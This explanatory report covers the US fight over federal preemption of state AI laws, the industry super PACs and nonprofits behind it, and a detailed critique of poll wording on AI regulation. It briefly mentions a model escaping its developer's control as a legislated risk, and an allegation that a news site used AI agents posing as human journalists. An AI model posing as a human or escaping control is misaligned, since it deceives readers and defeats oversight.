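# Does AI industry political messaging match public opinion on AI regulation?

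## The campaign for one national set of AI rules, and who runs it

The US Congress has passed no general statute on artificial intelligence (AI), while state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to trade-group figures in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). AI companies, their investors and their trade associations want Congress to replace these state laws with one national set of rules, and they say voters agree. Critics reply that polls show large majorities for stricter rules and against blocking states from regulating AI, and that the industry has manufactured its popular backing.

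Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more of companies than federal law does, or a floor, which lets them require more. A moratorium bans states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years, whether or not Congress writes any rules of its own. Campaigners on the industry side mostly speak of a "national standard", meaning one federal set of AI rules in place of differing state rules. The phrase doesn't specify how strict those rules would be, and much of the argument over polls is about that ambiguity.

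### The fight over preemption, 2025 to 2026

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the party's 2025 budget package, with no federal AI rules in exchange. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both supported it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (2025). On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. The margin shows that few senators would defend that ban, but it is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption in general, because Republicans proposed a new version within five months.

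Lawmakers circulated new preemption language that November, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders were considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to a Center for American Progress report, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Congress passes that defense bill every year, so it attracts measures that would struggle to pass alone. President Trump declared the same month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", a line quoted in a Washington Legal Foundation commentary on the politics of preemption (WLF, 2026). The defense-bill attempt failed too, as the think tank CSIS noted in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*.

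A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money in a federal broadband program. Many legislatures carried on despite the order, and six months later states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

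The next serious text came from both parties. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while sparing laws on how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the list of affected laws from Trahan's office:

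- California's AB 2013, which makes developers post summaries of their training data
- part of California's SB 942, on watermarking AI content
- the laws of California, New York and Illinois on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems

In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, and could have been fined up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements.

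Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts, and that state laws on child safety and consumer protection already did more. The sponsors could answer that the draft would leave state laws on the use of AI in place. The disagreement is about where development ends and use begins. For instance, a state rule on how chatbots interact with children governs use, but a company may have to change how it trains the model to comply.

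The sponsors narrowed the clause over seven weeks. They introduced their new bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It covers only models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the laws that would remain in force, including generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, and rules for those who deploy or use AI. The digital-rights group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases.

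On November 19, 2026, Trahan went further and published a summary that converts the clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would stand. Broadband Breakfast reported that the sponsors had not released the full text as of November 29. In early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws, and the House bill closest to the industry's goal is becoming something many in the industry did not ask for. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change in control, though a federal standard could still come.

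### Who is campaigning

Leading the Future is the industry's main electoral force. The network started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It is built around super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its launch release, published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), lists supporters including Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Republican strategist Zac Moffatt and Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto run the network. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose 2024 campaigns are the model for Leading the Future.

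Leading the Future says its main goal is to elect members of both parties who will support federal AI policy and prevent a fragmented, state-by-state approach, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). The three Democrats it endorsed had all said that AI needs regulation. Candidates can evidently hold that view and still support a national framework, so the phrase "national framework" is useful to politicians in both parties but doesn't indicate how strict the rules would be.

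Build American AI, the network's nonprofit offshoot, is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can campaign on issues without naming its donors. At its launch, it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. By August 2026, Build American AI held about $50 million in cash and was starting its own super PAC and a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Leading the Future must report its transfers, but outsiders cannot trace money that companies or executives gave the nonprofit directly.

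Trade associations lobby alongside these groups. TechNet, whose members are technology companies and their executives, favors a federal framework and has published polling that it presents as evidence of voter support. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also opposes individual state bills. In May 2026 it warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment" and asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but the governor signed it.

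Leading the Future is opposed by Public First, a super PAC network that favors stricter AI rules and has no connection with the polling firm of the same name. Carson founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Leading the Future*. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has described its work as a fight against "Big Tech". Yet in the spring of 2026 the nonprofit's only disclosed donor was Anthropic, the AI developer that makes Claude, then worth $380 billion. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the two camps as one industry. It counts more than $180 million in political giving, including from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that such sums drown out everyone else.

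### What Anthropic's draft bill shows about the split

Among these groups, Anthropic neither fully supports nor fully opposes preemption, but would accept it under a condition. In June 2026 the company urged Congress not to block state AI rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). A leak in October showed what Anthropic had in mind.

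On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would preempt some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have the department license and oversee them.

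Safety advocates, many of them Anthropic's usual allies, were furious about the draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted that reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and countered that a company circulating a bill is asking for what the bill contains.

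Anthropic conceded that its bill's wording on preempting state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Precision matters because courts would decide from a few words which state laws survive.

The companies and investors disagree about what federal rules, if any, should accompany preemption of state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them. Anthropic would accept preemption of some state laws in return for federal safety duties, though its critics think it was ready to settle for too little. A voter who favors "one national standard" could agree with any of these positions.

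### The industry's message

The industry campaigns talk mostly about policy. They repeatedly use the word "patchwork". At the launch, Moffatt and Vlasto said a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". China comes up nearly as often. Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and Build American AI's advertisements invite people to help the industry "beat China". The campaigns also argue that a startup cannot afford the lawyers it would need to follow fifty sets of rules, while a large company can.

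These arguments have some merit. CSIS, which opposes the attack on state AI laws, acknowledges that differing state laws on privacy and data breaches impose a significant compliance burden. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The size of the patchwork is also open to dispute. Only about one in nine state AI bills introduced in 2025 became law, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*, a review of state AI laws from 2023 to 2025, found growing agreement among them. The Institute interprets that agreement as a sign of what Americans want, but legislators wrote the laws, so it is only indirect evidence of public opinion.

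Whether voters want a single national standard is a separate question from whether it would save money or help against China. Leading the Future made no claim about voters' views on preemption in its launch release. It mentioned the hundreds of millions of people who use AI services every week, but using a product doesn't show who someone thinks should regulate it. The explicit claims of public support come from TechNet's polling and from Build American AI, which has advertised a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters.

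### When a campaign counts as astroturf

Critics call popular backing of this kind astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign that an interest group organizes and pays for as if it arose from ordinary citizens. A hidden sponsor, invented or paid supporters, or a false claim about what the public thinks would show astroturfing. Spending money on persuasion is not enough, since nearly every campaign does that.

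Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* traced Build American AI's list of sign-ups to advertisements on Google and Meta that had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March 2026, or roughly a dollar a name. Some advertisements told viewers that "Congress must act now" or asked them to support Trump's call for a national standard, without details of what the standard would contain. Someone who wanted tougher federal rules could therefore have signed up in good faith, although a letter template on the group's website called for clearing away "unnecessary regulations".

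The names appear to belong to real people, and nothing suggests that the group paid them. The group's link to Leading the Future is public, but its other donors are not. Calling the mailing list "grassroots" makes it look like astroturf, because it grew mainly through paid advertising. The list is evidence that some people responded to an advertisement, but not of how many Americans agree or whether those who signed would back the laws the group wants.

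A more serious allegation links Leading the Future to The Wire By Acutus, an automated news site that allegedly used AI agents posing as human journalists. The outlet Model Republic made this link in April 2026, according to doc.surf. If the link is real, it would be a clear case of hidden sponsorship.

### How to read the polls

Establishing that a claim about public opinion is false is harder than establishing the other facts, because it depends on polls, which differ in how they choose respondents and what they ask.

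Pollsters interview a sample and use it to estimate the views of the whole population. The margin of error is how far chance alone would usually move the result in either direction. For a simple random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, it is at most about 1/√*n*. That is roughly 3 percentage points for a thousand respondents and about 6 for a subgroup of 250 Republicans among them. A result of 52 to 48 among a thousand people could easily come from an evenly divided population.

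That arithmetic assumes a probability sample, in which pollsters pick respondents at random from the population. Many cheaper polls instead use opt-in panels of volunteers and weight the responses to match the country on traits such as age and education. These polls can be fairly accurate, but if volunteers differ from everyone else in a way the weights don't correct, interviewing more of them won't remove the resulting error, and the reported margin of error doesn't include it.

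The wording of a poll question can shift the result more than chance does. A forced-choice question offers only set answers, with no "don't know" and no "both". Suppose a pollster asks whether Congress should set one national AI standard or each state should write its own rules. Neither answer fits someone who wants a federal minimum that states may exceed, which has been Trahan's position since November. That person may well choose "national standard", and an advocate of preemption can then count them as a supporter.

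In a message test, pollsters ask respondents a question, present arguments, and then ask again to see whether opinion moves. Campaigns use these tests to choose their advertisements. The first answers estimate present opinion, while the later ones estimate what people might think after hearing those particular arguments. To interpret the later answers, a reader needs to know whether the pollster included the other side's case and how fairly the pollster put it.

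## The case that the public wants stricter rules than the industry does

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, makes the critics' case most fully in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo that collects more than twenty polls. The group concludes that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development, want aggressive regulation or even prohibition, and reject attempts to stop states from regulating. There is strong evidence that people want more regulation, but much weaker evidence that they oppose AI's development. Daniel Colson, whose organization commissioned several of the polls in the memo, told TIME in 2024 that voters don't see stopping AI as an option.

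### Support for more regulation

In August 2024, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About six in ten chose "not far enough", according to Public Citizen's summary. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported that 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans gave that answer, and that 16 percent of adults were unsure. The survey used a probability sample, since Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, according to its report *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

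Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, according to eWeek, and 56 percent of them shared the worry about too little regulation. Yet 47 percent of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11 percent of adults, so it is hard to argue that people want regulation only because they dislike AI or don't understand it. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to roughly half in 2023, and was 51 percent in 2024.

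YouGov has the best trend data because it has repeated one question since 2023. It lists industries and asks whether each should be more regulated, less regulated or neither. The figures below come from its *Regulation of Industries* (2023 and 2024) and *Industry Regulation* (2026).

| Views on regulating the AI industry | February 2023 | September 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more | 33% | 49% | 59% |
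| Somewhat more | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| No change | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Somewhat or much less | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Not sure | 16% | 14% | 8% |
| US adult citizens in the survey | 2,000 | 2,267 | 1,116 (683 asked about AI) |

Support for more AI regulation rose from 58 percent to 72 percent and then 79 percent, entirely because more people chose "much more." In the latest survey, 77 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation, but YouGov asked only 171 of them, so the margin of error is about 8 points.

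Americans' general preference for more regulation explains part of the support for regulating AI, but not the rise in that support since 2023. YouGov's *Americans prefer more regulation of major industries* (2024) found that in September 2024 more people wanted to increase regulation than to decrease it in all 40 industries on its list. Views on most industries had barely changed since 2023, while AI had climbed to the top of the list. In March 2026 AI was also 26 points ahead of "technology" in general.

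Small changes in wording also affect the results. Less than two weeks after the March survey, YouGov asked 1,099 people about regulating "artificial intelligence", without listing other industries (*AI*, 2026). Of these, 75 percent wanted more regulation, close to the earlier total, but only 48 percent said "much more".

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026. In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, the center reported that 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent said about the right amount, and 8 percent said too much. Seventy-seven percent of Democrats said "too little," compared with 53 percent of Republicans. Even among the few people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43 percent wanted the government to do more.

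By October the figures were higher. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reported a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in which 76 percent said the government was doing too little, including 68 percent of Republicans and 73 percent of daily AI users. Some of the gap between the two surveys may come from their different panels, but Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, also found an increase across its own polls. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, to 66 percent, with 12 percent wanting less. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month also found that most voters wanted new AI regulations (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*,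 2026).

Some polls show much thinner support. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats favor regulating AI. Smeltz and El Baz's *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* reports that only a plurality favored greater regulation when the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about AI and other advanced technologies in June 2025. So the majority ranges from narrow to four-fifths, depending on the question. The share opposed varies less. When pollsters offer a middle answer or a "not sure", 4 to 12 percent of people say they want less regulation or that there is already too much.

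### Which rules people support

Critics need polls about particular rules to show that the public wants stricter rules than the industry does, because general support for "more regulation" is consistent with the industry's message. Leading the Future says it wants a federal AI policy, and even a light federal law would add to the little federal regulation that exists now.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which Colson directs, has commissioned such polls since 2023. It advocates more cautious AI development, so its wording deserves a close look. On January 19–21, 2025, it asked 1,228 people to choose between two regulatory systems. In the first, companies would have to adopt safety measures and get approval from a government board before releasing advanced models. In the second, the rules would apply only to users, not to developers. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support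 AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73 percent chose the first, 7 percent the second, and 20 percent were unsure.

Those options leave a wide gap between them. A person who wants companies to publish their safety tests, but doesn't want a government board to license models, will probably pick the strict system. When people in the same poll had to choose between banning the development of more powerful AI and having no regulation, 48 percent chose the ban and 18 percent chose no regulation. This result shows how unpopular "no regulation" is, but it doesn't mean that 48 percent of Americans want a ban.

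AIPI's results look less extreme next to those of pollsters with no stake in the answer. In the summer of 2023, YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters for AIPI. *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (DailyAI, 2023) reported that 72 percent preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent preferred to speed it up. In September 2026, the AP-NORC center asked a probability sample of 2,140 adults a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. In Pew's February 2026 survey, roughly two-thirds answered "too fast", according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. AIPI found a larger majority three years earlier, when fewer people wanted regulation. Its wording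 probably enlarged that majority, but AP-NORC and Pew also found that most respondents thought AI was developing too fast.

Later polls by others also show support for strict rules. The survey firm Verasight polled 1,690 adults in July 2026 and reported the results in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It found that 89 percent supported making companies disclose safety-test results, 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 percent supported federal power to block a risky system. The question format partly explains such high support, since people readily agree to a protection when nobody has told them its downsides.

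The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to correct for that. It surveyed 1,202 adults online between July 30 and August 7, 2025. Respondents received a briefing on each proposal, rated how convincing they found each argument for and against it, and then gave a final decision. Experts from both sides of the debate reviewed the material.

The public finds the industry's arguments against regulation less convincing than the arguments for it. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), majorities of 59 to 69 percent found the arguments against regulating AI that makes important decisions about people convincing, including that excessive caution would hurt innovation and that private companies can respond to risks faster than the government. But 77 to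 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing. In the end, 79 percent supported making such systems pass a government test before use, including 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats. Government audits of systems already in use had 78 percent support, and 74 percent wanted companies to disclose training data to the government on request. All three figures were within two points of the program's 2024 results.

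This is the best evidence that people still support strict rules after hearing the industry's case against them. But the sample came from opt-in panels, and few voters will study a balanced briefing before they form a view. The briefing may also have raised support slightly. The questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025) cites studies of AI's economic benefits, but it introduces the proposals on current AI systems with a list of failures, such as incorrect information and biased treatment of some groups.

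The industry's positions are more permissive than the views in these polls. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI backed the 2025 moratorium, and even Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if a catastrophe were imminent. That is a much narrower power than the pre-release approval that AIPI asked about. The phrase "a risky system" in Verasight's question is vague, however, so some supporters may have had only catastrophes in mind.

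### Safety rules against speed

Gallup asked more directly about trading speed for safety in April and May 2025. It ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on keeping the United States ahead in technology and so is unlikely to sponsor a poll slanted toward caution. The poll asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent chose the rules, 9 percent chose speed and 11 percent were unsure. Among Republicans, 79 percent chose the rules.

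Minor objections to the sampling mostly wouldn't change an 80-to-9 result, and it is strong evidence against the claim that voters would trade safety for speed. But it doesn't show how much regulation they want. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted, so a supporter of California's safety law and a supporter of a minimal federal standard could both give the popular answer. The question was also about whether to "maintain" rules, so someone content with the rules of 2025 could agree without wanting any new ones. And "as quickly as possible" is an extreme position that most companies would avoid in public.

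Milder alternatives to strict regulation attract more support. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found in August 2026 that 59 percent of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The second option is close to what parts of the industry ask for, so this is a fairer test of public support for that position than Gallup's. Minimal regulation had less than half the support of strict regulation, but nearly three times the support that speed had in Gallup's poll.

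### Competition with China

Leading the Future and its allies argue that strict rules would help China win the AI race, and Americans do care about that race. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people from RAND's panel. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least a 6, and 37 percent rated it a 10. Their ratings of concern about China taking the lead were almost identical.

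RAND concluded that the public and the White House agreed, and they did agree on the goal of staying ahead. But RAND's two questions didn't mention regulation, so the answers don't show what people would give up for that goal. Gallup's survey gives at least a rough idea. It found that 80 percent want to keep safety rules and 79 percent want the US to lead. Those figures add up to 159 percent, so at least 59 percent must want both. Most Americans evidently don't think they have to choose between the two.

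People might answer differently if they were convinced that stricter rules would let China take the lead in AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) describes a May 2024 survey of over 2,000 adults that the polling firm Public First conducted for a technology-policy think tank. One question asked respondents to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly "even if" countries like China took the lead. According to ITIF (2024), the center's parent organization, 43 percent chose the frontier and 35 percent chose responsible development.

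A month later AIPI asked 1,040 people about China and got the opposite result. Half wanted the US to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing, while 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. In another question, AIPI described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred it.

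| Survey | The cautious option | The other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, May 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if China leads | Stay at the frontier | 35% to 43% |
| AIPI in TIME, June 2024 | Use the US lead to impose safety limits | Build fast to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| Gallup in Vigers and Lall, spring 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
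| Rutgers, August 2026 | Regulate strictly because of risks | Regulate minimally to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |

Caution loses only when the pollster says it would let China lead. AIPI instead presented caution as a way to protect national security. Neither wording is neutral, because experts and lawmakers disagree about whether safety rules would make the US lose its lead, and each wording assumes an answer. The Public First result is also more than two years old, and support for regulation has risen since. Still, it is the best evidence that the industry's China argument could work, and it shows why the industry devotes so much of its advertising to China.

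### Who people want to write the rules

The most quoted figure from Gallup's survey, which Public Citizen puts first in its list of polls, is that 97 percent of Americans agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Gallup's article doesn't explain how it arrived at that number. When asked who should create the rules, 54 percent chose the US government, 53 percent chose companies working together, and 16 percent said each company should write its own. Those add up to 123 percent, so people could pick more than one answer, and the 97 percent is probably everyone who picked at least one. If so, it includes people who want companies to regulate themselves, which makes it weak evidence that the public wants strict rules.

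The 54 percent who chose the government, a modest majority, is a better guide to support for binding public rules. A 2026 Fox News poll found a similar division, with slightly more voters assigning a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI to the tech industry (54 percent) than to the federal government (51 percent). Yet in the same poll, 80 percent wanted regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

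One reason for the split is that Americans doubt the government can regulate AI effectively. In Pew's 2024 survey, 62 percent had little or no confidence in its ability to do so, and by February 2026 that had risen to 67 percent. Party control seems to matter a lot. Republicans were the more doubtful party in 2024, under President Biden, but Democrats are now, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Industry groups could fairly cite these figures as a warning about giving officials too much power, but they would also have to mention that in both years 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly.

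People prefer regulators who seem independent of both the government and AI companies. In Gallup's survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for the companies themselves. When Navigator asked people in October 2026 to pick up to three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI, 48 percent picked independent experts, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent AI companies. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll reported the same month found that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). In AIPI's 2023 poll, 56 percent supported a federal AI agency and 14 percent opposed one, according to *Most Americans Want Federal AI Regulation* (2023). The appeal of the word "bipartisan" may explain some of the difference between those two polls.

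This distrust extends to laws companies propose. Verasight found that 43 percent of adults thought industry-drafted AI regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. So a voter can want federal rules and still distrust the ones the industry proposes.

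## The industry's case that voters want one national policy

The industry's best evidence is a pair of polls that TechNet commissioned from the survey firm Morning Consult in 2025. In June, according to TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 71 percent of 2,065 registered voters preferred a single national policy on AI development, while 29 percent preferred that each of the 50 states have its own. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports the same split among 1,978 registered voters in November. After respondents answered questions about state bills, China and startups, support for a national policy rose to 76 percent in June and 75 percent in November. TechNet (2025) announced that 76 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats favored a national policy in the November poll.

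The 42-point lead is far larger than the 2-point margin of error, and it held for more than five months. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has less at stake, asked a probability sample whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were unsure. Among people who picked a side, about 78 percent chose the federal government, a larger share than TechNet found. So the industry is right that most Americans with an opinion would rather have the federal government in charge of regulating AI than leave it to the states.

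Neither Leading the Future nor Build American AI appears to have published its own poll on preemption, so the industry's claim to popular support depends heavily on how TechNet worded its questions.

### How TechNet asked the question

The June survey began with general questions about the country, President Trump and respondents' own use of AI. TechNet then asked how concerned respondents were that adversaries like China could be winning the AI race, and 70 percent were concerned. Next it asked whether a single national standard was important so that America could set standards for the rest of the world. Sixty-three percent agreed, 16 percent disagreed and 22 percent had no opinion.

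TechNet asked its main question only after that. Respondents were asked to choose, "even if neither is exactly right", between a national development policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence". TechNet then asked nine more questions and repeated the choice.

Those nine questions consisted mostly of arguments for a national policy. Respondents heard that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year, that fifty changing sets of laws would burden small companies, and that a fragmented system might make it harder to beat China. Only one question included an argument for state regulation, a single sentence saying that federal regulation is too slow and that states should lead. In the same question, TechNet then asked how concerned respondents were that startups would struggle under conflicting state laws.

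Support for one national policy was already 71 percent before respondents heard most of the poll's arguments, and it rose to 76 percent after nine more questions. The national side gained 88 of 2,065 respondents, or a little over four points. The industry's critics could dismiss the 76 percent as the product of a one-sided message test, but if nine questions had so small an effect, the two earlier ones about China and global standards probably didn't create a 42-point lead.

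The choice of answers is a bigger problem. TechNet offered no "don't know" option on the main question, although between 14 and 23 percent of respondents chose it on the later questions that allowed it. If a fifth of the sample had no real opinion and split evenly when forced to choose, only 61 percent of the full sample favored a national policy and 19 percent favored the states. The missing option would then have inflated the headline figure, but a national policy would still lead by about three to one.

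The lack of a "both" option could have changed which answer got a majority. Voters who want a federal minimum that states may exceed had to choose one or the other, and many of them probably joined the 71 percent who chose a national policy. Just before the end of the poll, TechNet showed respondents a statement that included the claim that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", and 70 percent agreed with the statement. Respondents who believed that claim could then choose the national policy and expect state protections to survive.

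TechNet also didn't ask how strict the national policy should be. In Gallup's poll, 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, which suggests that most of TechNet's majority would want the policy to include some. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey from April 2025 in which 58 percent agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Party made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for traits such as ideology, age and education. Unlike TechNet, the Amherst researchers didn't ask which level of government should do the regulating.

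TechNet's wording is fairer than critics allow in one respect, because TechNet asked only about AI *development*. The Great American AI Act would likewise have preempted state laws on development but not those on use. The poll is therefore better evidence of support for a narrow bill like that than for the 2025 moratorium, which covered state AI rules in general.

### How TechNet reported the answers

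When TechNet announced the November results, it dropped the word "development" from the main finding and said that 75 percent wanted "a single national AI policy". That wording could apply to any state law on AI, including laws on AI use that respondents had not considered.

The announcement also said that 68 percent agreed states and localities "should not set security standards" for AI. Respondents had agreed with a statement about *national* security standards. Most people already think of national security as a federal job, so their agreement reveals little about whether they want a state to make a chatbot company protect teenagers. TechNet's June summary went further, turning respondents' agreement that state and local authorities "may not have" the knowledge to find security vulnerabilities into a finding that they "do not have" it.

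According to the headline on the November announcement, Americans overwhelmingly prefer Congress, "Not Individual States or Other Entities", to lead on AI policy. But TechNet had asked whether Congress, the president or someone else should decide on AI laws, without naming the states, so voters never directly compared Congress with their state legislature. Forty-nine percent chose Congress, a plurality well ahead of the president's 17 percent but not an overwhelming preference. Another 14 percent chose someone else, and 21 percent didn't know.

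### What polls on blocking state laws found

Opponents of preemption asked voters about a drawback that TechNet left out, the loss of state laws. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children and families, commissioned a survey of 1,022 voters from the polling firm Echelon Insights while Congress was considering the moratorium. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) reports that 59 percent opposed putting a ten-year ban into the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31 percent. When asked who should regulate AI, 73 percent chose both the states and the federal government, an option TechNet didn't offer.

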